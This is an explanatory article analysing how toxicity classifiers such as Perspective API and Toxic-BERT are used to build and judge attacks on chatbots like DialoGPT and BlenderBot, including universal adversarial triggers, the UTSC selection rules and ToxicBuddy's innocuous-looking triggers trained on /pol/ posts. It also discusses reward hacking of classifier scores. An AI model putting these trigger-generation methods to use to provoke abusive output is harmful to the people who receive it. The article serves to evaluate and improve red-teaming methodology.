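# Toxicity classifiers as both attack objective and success judge in chatbot attacks

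## How a toxicity score becomes an attack success rate

A toxicity classifier is a machine-learning model that scores a text, usually from 0 to 1, for how likely it is to be toxic, meaning insulting, hateful, threatening or otherwise abusive. Publishers and platforms use these classifiers to moderate comment sections. Researchers who test chatbots for safety send them messages meant to provoke an abusive reply, then use a classifier to count how often they succeeded. Many of these researchers also use a classifier, sometimes the same one, to find or train the attack. Using classifiers for both purposes is cheap and convenient, but it casts doubt on the published success rates, because an attack built with a classifier can exploit the classifier's mistakes.

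The experiments aim to prepare chatbots for hostile users. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) says any public chatbot needs this preparation, citing Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft had to retire in less than a day because of its racist and sexist messages. Looking for a chatbot's weak points by hand is slow and expensive. Automatic attacks can make thousands of attempts, and reading every reply would be tedious, so the judging is automated too.

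### From one reply to a percentage

The early experiments mostly targeted Microsoft's DialoGPT and Facebook AI Research's BlenderBot. Both are open-domain chatbots, meaning they chat about any subject rather than perform a specific task, and both learned to converse largely from Reddit threads. The BlenderBot that Xu and colleagues tested had trained on 1.5 billion Reddit examples, then on smaller sets of conversations that crowdworkers wrote to demonstrate personality, empathy and knowledge. Its developers used no safety technique in training, while DialoGPT's developers left offensive Reddit forums out of the data.

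An attack study sends a target chatbot a trigger, which is any text intended to provoke a toxic reply. A classifier scores the reply. If the score reaches a chosen threshold, the attempt counts as a success, and the share of successful attempts is the attack success rate. For example, *Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers* (Mehrabi, Beirami and colleagues, 2022) had DialoGPT play both sides of 100 conversations, with one side delivering an attack sentence on the third turn. The study scored the other side's next reply, using a threshold of 0.5 for one of its classifiers, and reported the percentage of conversations in which that reply was toxic. Under that threshold, a toxic reply added one percentage point to the result whether it scored 0.51 or 0.98, and a reply that scored 0.49 added nothing.

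### The classifiers and their training data

Perspective API is a free web service that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched in 2017. A program sends it text and gets back a probability score for one or more "attributes" (Rieder and Skop, 2021, *The fabrics of machine moderation*). The main attribute is toxicity, and Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* also lists severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexually explicit language. Jigsaw defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that would probably make someone leave a discussion. That definition suits a newspaper's comment section better than a private chat with a machine, which has no other participants who might leave.

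The training labels did not quite follow the definition either. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a critique that surveys 241 papers, reports that annotators could mark a comment as toxic for rudeness alone or for its expected effect alone, although the public definition requires both. It also reports that the training data contained 38 million records and that Jigsaw never documented who the annotators were. Perspective scores each text without the preceding conversation and ignores everything after the first 501 characters. Jigsaw has also retrained it without publishing version numbers. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says Perspective will run only until 31 December 2026.

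Toxic-BERT is an open alternative that anyone can download and keep unchanged. Like Perspective, it scores one text at a time. It comes from the Detoxify project, which trained its models on labelled comments that Jigsaw released for three public competitions. When an attack study finds that Toxic-BERT and Perspective both rate a reply as toxic, the two results are not independent evidence, because both models learned from Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues quote a warning from Detoxify's documentation that the models tend to score profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author".

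Facebook AI researchers built a separate line of dialogue safety classifiers, which label chatbot messages as safe or unsafe. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) first trained a classifier on nearly 150,000 comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles, about a tenth of them offensive. They then asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages that the classifier would label safe. A message counted as offensive if the worker thought it would not be "ok to send in a friendly conversation with someone you just ...". The team retrained the classifier on the messages that got through and repeated the process, collecting 1,000 offensive messages in each of three rounds. The workers quickly replaced swear words with negation, figures of speech and allusions that require some knowledge of the world.

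In a further round, Dinan and colleagues studied offence that depends on context. For example, "Yes, you should definitely do it!" is harmless unless it answers someone who has asked whether to hurt themselves. On messages that workers wrote as continuations of a conversation, a classifier that took the earlier turns as input reached an F1 score of 66.4, against 59.0 for the same design without them. (F1 combines missed offences and false alarms into one number with a maximum of 100.) Perspective and Toxic-BERT score only the reply, so in an attack study they will miss many replies of this sort.

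People had written all the messages in those datasets. Xu and colleagues came closer to the conditions of an attack by paying crowdworkers to goad chatbots into unsafe replies over 14-turn conversations and to label each reply. Three other workers checked the labels. The resulting dataset, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, holds 5,784 conversations and 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages are offensive, and a third of those came from the chatbots. A classifier trained on this and the older datasets, and given the preceding turns, scored an F1 of 80.8 on new conversations of the same kind, while the best classifier trained without the new data scored 61.5. A version given only the last message scored 78.3, so most of the gain came from the data rather than the context. Xu, Ju and colleagues presented the work again at a conference the following year, in *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational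 Agents* (2021).

### What a score of 0.7 means

According to Perspective's documentation, as quoted by a user in a GitHub discussion of Detoxify, a score of 0.8 means that 8 out of 10 people would perceive the comment as toxic. A classifier is calibrated if its scores match real frequencies in this way, but calibration depends on the mix of texts. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores on a set that was half toxic and half harmless, which is a larger share of toxic text than most chatbots produce.

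Bayes' rule gives the size of the resulting distortion. Suppose a score *s* is exactly the probability of toxicity in an evenly split set, and the real share of toxic texts is *b*. Then the odds that a text with that score is toxic are

s / (1 − s) × b / (1 − b)

At a score of 0.5 the first factor equals 1, so the probability of toxicity is *b*. A reply that scores exactly 0.5, a popular threshold, is therefore no more likely to be toxic than a reply picked at random. If 5% of replies are toxic, a score of 0.7 corresponds to a probability of about 11%, and a score of 0.9 to about 32%. These figures are only a rough guide because they assume that the normalisation worked perfectly and that chatbot replies resemble the texts used for it.

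In *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020) sampled 1,000 tweets addressed to candidates in Britain's 2017 general election, spread evenly over the range of Perspective scores, and had five trained annotators label each one. A tweet that scored about 0.7 had only about a 0.2 probability of being labelled toxic by a majority of the annotators. Still, a randomly chosen toxic tweet outscored a randomly chosen harmless one about 90% of the time. At least on this material, then, the score ranks texts well but is a poor estimate of the probability that a text is toxic.

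The choice of threshold can change a result several times over. One candidate in the same study received two tweets that scored above 0.8 and ten that scored above 0.7. Perspective's developers recommended 0.8 for moderation, and the GitHub discussion suggests 0.7 as a starting point for Detoxify. Attack studies have often used lower thresholds. In *Why So Toxic?*, Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022) counted a BlenderBot reply as toxic if it scored 0.5 or higher, the same threshold that Mehrabi and colleagues used for Perspective. A low threshold is not wrong in itself, but it flags more harmless replies as well as more toxic ones, and the reported rate depends on both.

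### Correcting an observed rate for classifier errors

Three quantities describe that balance, each measured against reference labels that usually come from people. Recall is the share of toxic replies that the classifier flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless replies that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged replies that are toxic. Papers on classifiers tend to report precision and recall, but interpreting an attack success rate often requires the false positive rate.

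The flagged replies consist of toxic ones that the classifier caught and harmless ones that it flagged by mistake, which gives

observed rate = recall × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

If 50 of 1,000 replies are toxic, the true attack success rate is 5%. A classifier with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 4% would flag 40 of the toxic replies and 38 of the 950 harmless ones. A study using this classifier would report 78 successes, or 7.8%. Only about half of those would be real, even though the classifier labels about 95% of all replies correctly.

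The cause is the size of the two groups. When toxic replies are rare, even a small error rate on the huge harmless group yields as many flags as a high recall on the tiny toxic one. With the same classifier, the picture changes with the true rate as follows:

| True rate | Observed rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| 1% | 4.8% | 17% |
| 5% | 7.8% | 51% |
| 20% | 19.2% | 83% |
| 50% | 42.0% | 95% |

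An attack that never works would still appear to succeed 4% of the time. The classifier overcounts successes when the true rate is below about 17%. Above that, it undercounts, because it misses toxic replies more often than it flags harmless ones. False positives are therefore the biggest concern for studies that report success rates in the low single digits.

Error rates of this size are realistic. On the Wikipedia comments, the first classifier of Dinan and colleagues had a precision of 85% and a recall of 82%. About a tenth of the comments were offensive, which implies a false positive rate of roughly 1.5%. If only 1% of texts were offensive, the classifier's precision would drop to about 35%. After three rounds of training on adversarial messages, recall on the Wikipedia comments rose to 86% and precision fell to 71%, which implies a false positive rate of nearly 4%. On the hardest adversarial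 messages, this later classifier's recall was only 50%, so a recall figure from one kind of text may be badly off for another.

The same is true of the false positive rate. Xu and colleagues ran one of the 2019 classifiers on casual conversations between crowdworkers who had been told not to use toxic language, and it flagged 3.9% of the messages. If a classifier flags toxic texts more readily than harmless ones, its false positive rate can't exceed the share of all texts it flags. The false positive rate on these messages was therefore at most 3.9%, and probably close to that if the workers followed instructions. The classifier flagged 4.4% of DialoGPT's replies in the same conversations, a rate hard to distinguish from that for polite human messages. It flagged only 1.8% of BlenderBot's replies, so the upper limit on its false positive rate there was less than half the limit for the human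 messages.

A study that knows its error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. For the worked example it gives (7.8 − 4) / (80 − 4), which is 5%. This estimate is much more sensitive to the false positive rate than to recall. Changing recall from 80% to 70% or 90% moves it to 5.8% or 4.4%, while changing the false positive rate from 4% to 2% or 6% moves it to 7.4% or 2.4%. Small samples add more uncertainty. If 8 out of 100 replies are flagged, the corrected rate is about 5.3% with a standard error of around 3.6 points, so an experiment of that size can barely distinguish a modest success rate from zero.

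Comparisons between attacks are more reliable. If the classifier makes errors at the same rates on the replies to both attacks, subtracting one observed rate from the other cancels the false positives. Attacks with true rates of 5% and 10% would have observed rates of 7.8% and 11.6%. The order is right, but the gap shrinks from 5 to 3.8 percentage points, and the better attack looks about 1.5 times as effective instead of twice. Equal error rates are the assumption most likely to fail when a classifier has helped to build one of the attacks.

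### Four jobs for one classifier

An attack study can use a classifier in four ways. The classifier can screen triggers, so that the attacker keeps only messages with the desired score. It can label training data by sorting past replies into toxic and harmless, so that an attack model can learn which triggers worked. Its score can be the objective that the attack is built or trained to raise. It can also judge whether a reply counts as a success. Si and colleagues used Perspective in three of these ways, to screen the triggers, to label the exchanges from which their attack model learned, and to judge the replies.

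Using the same classifier to screen triggers and judge replies is the mildest overlap, because the classifier scores two different texts, and a mistake about the trigger does not by itself cause a mistake about the reply. However, Xu and colleagues observe that their chatbots frequently copy their input. If a trigger contains a word the classifier wrongly treats as toxic, the reply may repeat that word, and the classifier will then make the same error again.

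Labelling is more troublesome, especially when toxic replies are rare. In the 1% row of the table, five out of every six replies labelled toxic are harmless. An attack model that learns from the triggers for replies labelled toxic therefore mostly learns to elicit harmless replies that the classifier mistakes for toxic ones. If the same classifier later acts as judge, it counts those replies as successes.

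The overlap distorts the attack success rate most when the attack has optimised the replies being judged. An attacker rewarded for every high-scoring reply gains nothing extra from a toxic reply over a harmless one with the same score, so it will drift towards whichever kind is easier to obtain. This is reward hacking, which means raising a measured score without achieving what the score was supposed to measure. The false positive rate from a test on ordinary replies then no longer applies, because the attack selects for false positives, and the correction formula that relies on that rate fails too. Choosing the highest-scoring of many replies has a similar effect without any training.

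Xu and colleagues identified the same problem in defenses. Some of their chatbots passed each draft reply through a safety classifier and replaced it if the classifier flagged it. If the same classifier then grades such a chatbot, they wrote, "it will appear to be perfect". They doubted that using a held-out judge, one that played no part in building the system under test, would be enough, because much of the result would then depend on how similar the two classifiers are. For an attack tuned on Toxic-BERT and judged by Perspective, the similarity could be considerable, because both have roots in Jigsaw's labels. For systems with a built-in classifier, Xu and colleagues recommended relying only on human judgments.

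## Picking attack sentences by toxicity score: the 2022 tests on DialoGPT

The 2022 experiments grew out of an attack that did not use a toxicity classifier as its objective or its judge. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for short strings that make a language model misbehave whatever input follows them. They attacked GPT-2, among other models, an OpenAI system that continues any text it receives. The same search also works on chatbots, although GPT-2 is not one.

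### An attack without a classifier

Wallace and colleagues wrote thirty short racist statements and looked for a trigger that would make GPT-2 more likely to produce them. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Anyone with access to the model can therefore compute how likely it is to produce a given statement. In the notation that Mehrabi and colleagues later used, the objective for a trigger *t* is

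objective(t) = Σ log P(yᵢ | t, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

where the sum runs over every token yᵢ of every target statement y. The search starts from a meaningless string, such as "a" repeated six times. At each position it uses the model's gradients to estimate which replacement tokens would raise the objective most, tries the 100 most promising and keeps the best. It stops when no replacement helps.

For GPT-2, the search produced a nonsensical string of six tokens, the last of which was a word for Black people. The aim was free text similar in content to the thirty statements, not a verbatim copy, so success could not be checked by exact match, and someone had to decide whether each output was racist. Another experiment in the same paper, in which the trigger planted a false answer in a question-answering system, did not require this judgment because an attempt succeeded only if the system's answer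 matched the planted one exactly.

Wallace and colleagues read 100 outputs and assigned each to one of four categories. They labelled 63 as explicitly racist, 20 as racial but not offensive, 25 as offensive but not racist, and 2 as neither racial nor offensive. Because only 2 were neither, they reported that 98% were racial, offensive or both. However, the four counts total 110, so at least one of the figures is wrong. The counts for a larger version of GPT-2 (58, 18, 21 and 3) correctly total 100.

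The main result still holds despite this slip, because the researchers also ran a control. When they gave GPT-2 only the last word of the trigger, 2% of 100 outputs were explicitly racist, compared with 63% for the full trigger. Sampling error on the 63% is about 9 points either way, and no plausible amount of mislabelling would explain the 61-point gap. The exact rate is less certain, because the researchers were grading their own attack and acknowledged that such labels are "highly subjective". But the search did not use a classifier, so it could not exploit a classifier's mistakes.

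### Ten candidates and three selection rules

Mehrabi and colleagues used this attack, which they called UAT, as their baseline. They objected that its triggers are gibberish, which a simple filter could catch. They measured this with perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns a text lower probability. Ordinary DialoGPT conversation had an average perplexity of about 39, while the UAT triggers averaged about 10 million.

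Their first remedy, UAT-LM, adds the trigger's log-probability to the objective so that the search favours more natural word sequences. Perplexity fell to about 10,000, which is still high enough to make the trigger conspicuous. Like UAT, UAT-LM uses no classifier. Si and colleagues later re-tested this attack.

The third attack, UTSC ("unigram trigger with selection criteria"), is the first to use the toxicity classifier. The attacker runs the UAT search for a single word instead of six tokens, repeating it from different starting words to get ten seed words. It then gives DialoGPT the conversation so far with each seed word, and DialoGPT generates a candidate sentence for each. A toxicity classifier scores the ten candidates, and the attacker uses the scores to pick one to send to the target chatbot. Because DialoGPT generates the sentence from the conversation, it usually reads much better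 than a UAT trigger. Sentences from the strongest version of UTSC had an average perplexity of about 160.

There are three versions, which differ only in how they choose among the ten candidates:

- UTSC-1 sends the candidate with the highest toxicity score.
- UTSC-2 sends the lowest-scoring candidate that still reaches the threshold for toxicity. If none reaches it, UTSC-2 sends the highest-scoring one.
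- UTSC-3 sends the candidate with the lowest score.

For example, if three candidates score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 and the threshold is 0.5, UTSC-1 would send the first, UTSC-2 the second and UTSC-3 the third. The score can come from one classifier or an average of several. For their main results, Mehrabi and colleagues averaged Toxic-BERT, Perspective API and the dialogue safety classifier from Xu and colleagues.

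The same three classifiers then judged whether the attack succeeded. This is only partly circular, because they screened the attacker's sentences but judged the target's replies. The attacker gets no feedback on the reply's score, so it can't optimise for replies that the classifiers misjudge. Choosing the best of ten sentences is also weak optimisation compared with thousands of training steps. The main remaining risk is that the target's reply repeats a word that the classifiers wrongly flag as toxic.

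A classifier can also flag harmless replies as toxic, even when the same classifier wasn't used to choose the attack. In one of the paper's sample conversations, about how adorable cats are, UTSC-1 sends "racist cat" and the target replies "I hate cats". UTSC-3 gets the same reply by sending "letter of disapproval". The paper uses both exchanges to demonstrate a defence that replaces a reply only if a classifier has flagged it, so the classifier must have counted "I hate cats" as toxic.

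### Three classifiers and 900 human ratings

The attacker and the target were both the small version of DialoGPT. Half of the 100 conversations opened with a sentence from Wizard of Wikipedia, a dataset of mostly neutral topics, and half with a sentence from Reddit, where the topics were more sensitive. Mehrabi and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 for Perspective and the developers' default thresholds for Toxic-BERT and the safety classifier. They ran the experiment once.

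UAT-LM and UTSC-1 were the most effective attacks according to Toxic-BERT and Perspective, but the original UAT was the most effective according to the safety classifier. Mehrabi and colleagues describe Toxic-BERT as the least sensitive of the three classifiers and the safety classifier as the most sensitive. As expected, UTSC-1 was the strongest of the UTSC versions and UTSC-3 the weakest. The topic made little difference, and the attacks worked at least as well on the neutral openings as on the sensitive ones.

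Some of those toxic replies would have occurred without an attack. Xu and colleagues ran an older Facebook classifier on DialoGPT's replies to ordinary Reddit threads, and it flagged 21.4% of them according to their results table, or 19.9% according to their text. When they forced DialoGPT to write longer replies, the rate fell to 10.0%. The same classifier flagged 16.5% of replies written by people. A 20% rate from a dialogue safety classifier therefore means little on its own. Mehrabi and colleagues plotted results for conversations with and without an attack, and the difference between the two is more informative than either result alone.

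Mehrabi's team also hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to rate the conversations from UAT, UAT-LM and UTSC-1. Three workers rated each of the 100 conversations per attack, for 900 ratings in all. These ratings played no part in choosing the attack sentences, so the workers were a fully held-out judge. For each attack, they rated the reply toxic about 20% of the time, close to Perspective's figure.

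The rating of 20% is not very precise. For a rate of 20% on 100 conversations, the standard error is

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 100) = 0.04

or 4 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about 8 points either way. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 28%. Having three ratings per conversation narrows the margin only to about 6.5 points, because ratings of the same reply tend to agree. If two attacks both score about 20% and their conversations count as independent samples, the margin on the difference between them is about 11 points. The experiment could easily have missed a sizeable difference between the attacks, and the small differences in the classifiers' rankings may be chance.

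The workers also disagreed fairly often. The paper reports their agreement as Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if raters agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. It was 0.53 for UAT and UTSC-1, and 0.58 for UAT-LM. If a fifth of ratings are toxic, a kappa of 0.53 means that two workers gave the same label about 85% of the time, mostly on harmless replies. When one worker called a reply toxic, a second agreed only about 62% of the time.

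Matching totals don't mean that Perspective and the workers flagged the same replies as toxic. Suppose 20% of replies are toxic and a classifier has a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 10%. In every hundred replies, it flags 12 of the 20 toxic ones and 8 of the 80 harmless ones, so it also reports 20%, even though 8 of its 20 flags are wrong. Mehrabi and colleagues write that Perspective agreed most closely with humans, but they support this with overall rates, which can't rule out such a case.

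The human ratings also lack a baseline, because the workers rated no conversations without an attack. Their 20% is evidence that the target produced toxic replies, but not of how many the attack caused. The automatic comparison is still the best evidence for that. The researchers tried to provoke DialoGPT by hand as well and succeeded in 10% of cases, which they considered in line with the automatic attacks.

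### Selecting with one classifier and judging with another

Mehrabi and colleagues tested whether their attacker was overfitting the classifiers. They let it select sentences with Toxic-BERT alone and then judged the replies with Perspective and the safety classifier. The success rates were comparable to those of the attacker that used all three. The attacks also transferred when they repeated the test with other choices of classifier. They concluded that the attack produces "actual toxic language rather than fooling the toxicity classifier".

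The paper's appendix allows a more direct check. It lists Perspective's average score for the target's replies under each selection rule and each choice of classifier:

| Selection rule | All three | Toxic-BERT | Perspective | Safety classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTSC-1 (highest score) | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| UTSC-2 (lowest score above threshold) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| UTSC-3 (lowest score) | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

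Using Perspective both to pick attack sentences and to score replies did not detectably inflate the result. With UTSC-1, replies score 0.21 on average when Perspective picks the sentences, compared with 0.19 for Toxic-BERT and 0.20 for the safety classifier. The standard error of such a difference is about 0.03, so any inflation was too small to detect with 100 conversations. The selection rule matters much more, since the average reply score with all three classifiers falls by 0.10 between UTSC-1 and UTSC-3, about four times the standard error of that change.

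UTSC-2 is harder to interpret than the other two because its attack sentences did not always reach its toxicity threshold. When it used Perspective alone with a threshold of 0.5, their scores averaged just 0.50 and varied widely, so some must have been below the threshold. In those conversations, none of the ten candidates scored high enough, and the fallback rule applied.

Another reason the columns look alike is that the classifiers mostly agreed about which attack sentences were toxic. Under UTSC-1, the selected sentences had an average Perspective score of 0.61 when Perspective chose them, 0.57 when Toxic-BERT did, and 0.53 when the safety classifier did. Under UTSC-3, every average was 0.10 or lower. Swapping the classifier therefore changed the attack little, so the test was unlikely to expose overfitting.

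The experiment already included a better control, UAT-LM, which uses no classifier in its search. It matched UTSC-1 on Perspective and Toxic-BERT, and the human raters put both at about 20%, so an attack can evidently reach these rates without using a classifier in its search. Given the sampling error, this doesn't prove that UTSC-1 gained nothing from the overlap between its objective and the judge, but it makes a large artificial gain unlikely.

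### The shared ancestry of Toxic-BERT and Perspective

Toxic-BERT and Perspective both have roots in Jigsaw's labels, so transfer between them is weak evidence that the replies were toxic. Unitary, the company behind Detoxify, says it trained the original Detoxify model on the Wikipedia comments from Jigsaw's 2018 competition. The model scored 0.986 on the competition's measure, against 0.989 for the top entry, so it reproduces Jigsaw's labelling very closely. Hartmann and colleagues recount that Perspective grew out of a project with Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia. They argue that agreement with labels from the same annotation scheme shows only that a model follows that scheme, not that the scheme captures toxicity.

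Agreement between two classifiers is weaker evidence of toxicity when they share mistakes. Suppose each flags 4% of harmless replies. If their mistakes are independent, both flag only 0.16% of harmless replies, so a double flag is strong evidence of toxicity. If half of their mistakes are shared, both flag 2%, more than twelve times as many.

According to Unitary's *How well can we detoxify comments online?*, comments mentioning race, religion or gender were more often labelled toxic in Jigsaw's early data, so models tended to treat the words themselves as toxic. A search aimed at hateful target statements is likely to turn up seed words of this kind. If the chatbot then repeats one in a harmless reply, both classifiers may make the same mistake and flag the reply as toxic.

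The safety classifier is a more independent judge, but not fully independent. Every version that Xu and colleagues tested was also trained on Wikipedia comments, from a dataset they credit to the same 2017 Wikimedia project.

However, adding the crowdworkers' chat messages to the training data made the classifier much better at detecting offensive chat. An earlier classifier trained only on the Wikipedia comments scored an F1 of 68.1 on ordinary offensive chat messages. Training on such messages as well raised this to 88.0, while the score on Wikipedia comments fell only slightly, from 83.3 to 82.1. The chat data evidently contained kinds of offence that the Wikipedia comments did not.

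Transfer from Toxic-BERT to the safety classifier is therefore better evidence than transfer to Perspective. But because the safety classifier is so sensitive, only the increase over the unattacked conversations counts as evidence. The human ratings depend on neither Jigsaw's labels nor Facebook's, so they are the strongest support for the claim that a substantial minority of the replies were toxic.

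### What happened when Toxic-BERT guided the replies

The defence in the same paper provides a harsher test of whether results transfer between classifiers, because it uses Toxic-BERT's verdict on the output itself. Mehrabi and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 on 100,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that often lead language models into toxic text. They counted toxic outputs before and after, with all three classifiers:

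| Judge | Reduction in toxic outputs |
|---|---|
| Toxic-BERT, which guided the defence | 81% |
| Perspective | 31% |
| Safety classifier | 23% |

The first row alone suggests that the defence achieved a four-fifths reduction, but the held-out judges measured a reduction of less than a third. With this many prompts, sampling error can't explain the gap. In the DialoGPT conversations, the defence achieved a 100% reduction on Toxic-BERT for every attack and smaller reductions on the other two classifiers. Xu and colleagues had predicted this outcome for systems judged by their own classifier.

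The gap may exist because the defence overfitted to Toxic-BERT, removing the particular words that raised Toxic-BERT's score but leaving text that was still offensive. It could also exist because the defence acts only on outputs that Toxic-BERT flags, and Toxic-BERT is the least sensitive of the three classifiers. Suppose Perspective flagged everything that Toxic-BERT flagged and 2.6 times as many outputs in total. Even if the defence made 81% of the outputs flagged by Toxic-BERT inoffensive, Perspective's count would fall by only 31%, because the defence would not have changed the rest. For the safety classifier, the corresponding ratio is about 3.5.

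The order of the three reductions fits both explanations, because Perspective is closer to Toxic-BERT in origin and sensitivity than the safety classifier is. One could test the explanations by having people label only the outputs that Toxic-BERT had flagged, before and after the defence. If coverage explains the gap, people should find that about four-fifths of the toxic outputs in that group had become harmless. They should find many still toxic despite a low Toxic-BERT score if the cause is overfitting.

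## ToxicBuddy: one API as filter, training label and judge

Si and colleagues built ToxicBuddy, an attack that generates harmless-looking triggers for toxic replies. Such triggers are a practical worry because a filter that checks only the user's messages would let them through. To build the attack, the researchers used toxicity scores of the target's replies, which the 2022 attacks on DialoGPT did not use. They used Perspective API to judge whether a trigger was harmless and whether the reply was toxic, both when gathering training data and when counting successes.

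### Turning forum posts into triggers

Si and colleagues began with a million posts from /pol/, a 4chan politics board notorious for abuse, and added posts from four Reddit forums. They sent each post as an opening message to two chatbots, the smallest BlenderBot (90 million parameters) and TwitterBot (over 700 million parameters, fine-tuned on tweets). They scored every post and reply with Perspective, using 0.5 as the toxicity threshold.

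The pairs of interest were non-toxic posts with toxic replies. They made up 5.21% of the /pol/ exchanges with BlenderBot and 2.68% of those with TwitterBot, but at most 1.46% of the exchanges on any Reddit forum. With BlenderBot, they outnumbered the pairs in which both post and reply were toxic (3.17%), but only because most posts were non-toxic. About 11% of toxic posts got a toxic reply, compared with 7% of non-toxic posts.

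Si and colleagues fine-tuned a small GPT-2 on the non-toxic /pol/ posts that had drawn toxic replies, so that it learned to write similar posts. They did this separately for each chatbot, with roughly 52,000 posts for BlenderBot and 27,000 for TwitterBot. The training data contained no replies or scores, and GPT-2 received no reward for a successful trigger. Perspective affected the attack only through the choice of training posts, which is a much weaker influence than direct optimisation.

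The researchers then sampled 3,000 new triggers from each GPT-2 and sent them to the chatbot that had supplied its training data. An attempt succeeded if Perspective scored the trigger below 0.5 and the reply at 0.5 or above. The attack succeeded 23.47% of the time on TwitterBot, nearly nine times the rate for raw /pol/ posts. On BlenderBot it succeeded only 2.70% of the time, about half the rate for raw posts, so training on Perspective's labels did not guarantee success even when Perspective was also the judge. Si and colleagues suggest that this BlenderBot is so sensitive to wording that small changes make a trigger fail.

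### Choosing examples by their reply scores

Two refinements raised the TwitterBot rate. One made GPT-2 begin each trigger with one of the 30 most common three-word phrases from the training posts, and the rate rose to 32.60%. Only 8 of the 30 phrases triggered toxic replies.

The other refinement used Perspective's score as a crude objective. Si and colleagues grouped the training posts into 100 clusters by meaning, ranked the clusters by the average toxicity score of the replies, and trained GPT-2 on only the top 25. The success rate rose from 23.47% to 37.67%, and the average reply score from 0.31 to 0.43. When they instead chose the 25 clusters with the least toxic posts, the success rate reached 31.70%, so they could get more than half of the gain in success rate without selecting on reply scores.

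These rates are the highest in the paper and the least well checked. Si and colleagues report only Perspective's classifications for them, and their human check of TwitterBot covered its replies to forum posts, not its replies to ToxicBuddy. Perspective's errors on TwitterBot's replies could have entered both the training data and the success count, and favouring the clusters with the highest reply scores may have made this worse. The 37.67% may be mostly genuine, but confirming it would require a second judge.

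### A second judge on unfamiliar chatbots

Si and colleagues did use a second judge, the dialogue safety classifier, for which they cite Xu and colleagues. They used it for three chatbots that were not used in the training: the medium and large BlenderBots and the medium DialoGPT. All three received triggers from the GPT-2 trained on TwitterBot's data.

| Target chatbot | Triggers | Perspective | Safety classifier |
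|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot-medium | Original | 3.27% | 2.90% |
| | Top clusters | 4.03% | 3.67% |
| | Common openings | 3.97% | 3.47% |
| BlenderBot-large | Original | 6.67% | 5.80% |
| | Top clusters | 10.57% | 9.43% |
| | Common openings | 9.90% | 8.63% |
| DialoGPT | Original | 8.27% | 3.70% |
| | Top clusters | 10.43% | 3.63% |
| | Common openings | 10.70% | 3.27% |

False positives on ordinary replies can't explain Perspective's rates. When Si and colleagues sent the chatbots 3,000 harmless sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, Perspective flagged the replies to only 0.23% of them as toxic on DialoGPT and BlenderBot-large, and 0.03% on BlenderBot-medium. It must therefore rarely mislabel ordinary replies. However, ToxicBuddy's triggers steer the conversation towards race, politics and people the user dislikes, and Perspective may make more mistakes on replies about those subjects.

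On BlenderBot-large, training on the top clusters multiplied the rate of offensive replies by 1.58 according to Perspective and by 1.63 according to the safety classifier. If the refinement had only found more replies that Perspective misjudges, a classifier with different training data would be unlikely to show such a similar increase. The two classifiers could still share some mistakes, since both were trained partly on Wikipedia comments, but this is good evidence that the refined triggers provoked offensive replies more often.

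On DialoGPT, the success rate with the common openings rose from 8.27% to 10.70% as judged by Perspective, but fell from 3.70% to 3.27% as judged by the safety classifier. With 3,000 attempts per set, the rise is about three standard errors and the fall less than one, so the safety classifier's rate is better described as flat. If it had grown in the same proportion as Perspective's, it would have reached about 4.8%. The extra successes are therefore mostly replies that Perspective flags and the safety classifier does not.

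They could be false positives. In one of the paper's DialoGPT examples, the trigger asks whether anyone hates "this guy", and the model replies "I hate him so much". That repeats a hostile word from a trigger that Perspective had rated harmless, and readers could reasonably disagree about whether the reply is toxic.

But the safety classifier may be worse at detecting offensive messages from DialoGPT. In the adversarial conversations that trained Xu and colleagues' best classifier, fewer than 3% of the chatbot messages came from DialoGPT, and nearly all the rest came from versions of BlenderBot-large. If Si and colleagues used that classifier, those conversations had given it far more examples of BlenderBot's style than of DialoGPT's.

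The paper's test of defences provides a third measure of toxicity. One defence blocked messages that an older Facebook safety classifier flagged, so the drop in ToxicBuddy's success rate shows how often that classifier flagged exchanges that Perspective had counted as successes. On DialoGPT, the drop was 5.34 percentage points for the original triggers, 6.87 for the common openings and 7.53 for the top clusters. The smaller of these two increases is about 2.5 standard errors, which suggests that at least part of the rise measured with Perspective on DialoGPT was real. If the filter also screened the triggers, though, it blocked some exchanges because of the trigger and not the reply.

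It is also unclear how Si and colleagues calculated the safety classifier's rate. They define it as the percentage of all replies that the classifier labels unsafe. Yet across 18 combinations of chatbot and trigger set, including their baselines, it never exceeds Perspective's rate, which counts only non-toxic triggers that get toxic replies. When they sent BlenderBot-large openly offensive messages, both rates were 1.00%. Perspective's rate had to be low because toxic triggers can't count as successes, but the safety classifier's rate, as defined, has no such restriction. In a similar test, *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) reports that an older safety classifier flagged 26.67% of the same chatbot's replies to offensive messages, while Perspective flagged 17.22%.

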